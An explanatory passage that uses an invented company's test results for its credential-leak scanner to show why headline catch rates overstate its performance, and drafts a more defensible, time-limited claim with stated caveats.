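The invented company's engineers tested version 3.1 of their scanner from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They generated 300 working keys on test accounts and put them in ordinary commits, with 60 keys in each of five kinds of place, all in files that the scanner opens. They also hired an outside programmer for two days and gave that person access to the scanner's code and every verdict.

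| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen known-bad cases | Caught 8 of 8 | The scanner still refuses these eight files |
| Files in a sample of real commits | Scanned 412 of 460 | It never examined 48 of the files, or 10% |
| Rules switched off one at a time | Tests noticed 7 of 20 | Thirteen of these rules could disappear without any test failing |
| Seeded keys, all kinds | Caught 282 of 300 | It catches 94% of this mixture in files that it opens |
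| Seeded keys without quotation marks in configuration files | Caught 42 of 60 | It misses about 30% of this kind |
| Adversarial cases | Missed 9 of 40 | A skilled person with the code can get keys through |

The marketing department would be overclaiming if it wrote "Our scanner catches 94% of leaked credentials and 100% of known cases," even though both percentages appear in the results.

The 94% catch rate depends on what share of the keys were seeded in configuration files. Those files held a fifth of the seeded keys and all 18 that the scanner missed. If half of real leaks were in such files, the same scanner would catch 85% of them (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100%). It also catches nothing in the files it skips. If keys were as common in those files as in the others, the rate across all files would be about 76% (85% × 412/460).

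The 100% catch rate comes from eight files that the engineers chose because the scanner should refuse them. If the files had been a random sample, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 31%, but they weren't, so even that bound doesn't apply.

The 9 misses out of 40 do not give a miss rate of 22.5% either, because the programmer revised the cases after each verdict and the later ones built on earlier successes. It would be more useful to tell a customer, for example, that the first key got through after three hours and that the nine accepted cases used three different gaps.

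The 13 unprotected rules are a reason to give the claim an early expiry date, though they do not make the scanner any worse today. The engineers also have to state that they did not measure the false-positive rate or try keys from providers for which the scanner has no rule.

A defensible claim would read:

> In tests from 30 November to 4 December 2026, version 3.1 of the scanner caught 282 of 300 working keys that the company's engineers had placed in ordinary commits. It caught all 240 keys in four kinds of place, but only 42 of 60 in configuration files without quotation marks, where the true miss rate could be as high as 41% (95% bound). These results apply only to files the scanner opens, and it skipped 48 of 460 files in a sample of real commits. An outside programmer with access to the code and the verdicts got a key past the scanner after three hours and found three gaps in two days.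 The company has not measured the false-positive rate or tested keys from providers the scanner has no rule for. This claim expires after 90 days, or earlier if the company changes any rule, exclusion or file limit, if a provider changes its key format, or if someone publishes a way past the scanner.

The 41% bound also holds only if the 60 keys are independent cases. If the engineers placed them all in copies of a few configuration files, the bound should be higher.

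A company may object that publishing this would help attackers. The claim reveals little about the three gaps, but it does point attackers to configuration files. The company could fix that fault first and test again with fresh keys. Otherwise, it could publish a redacted version, as the AI Security Institute suggests, and give the full record to an outside reviewer and to customers who rely on the scanner.
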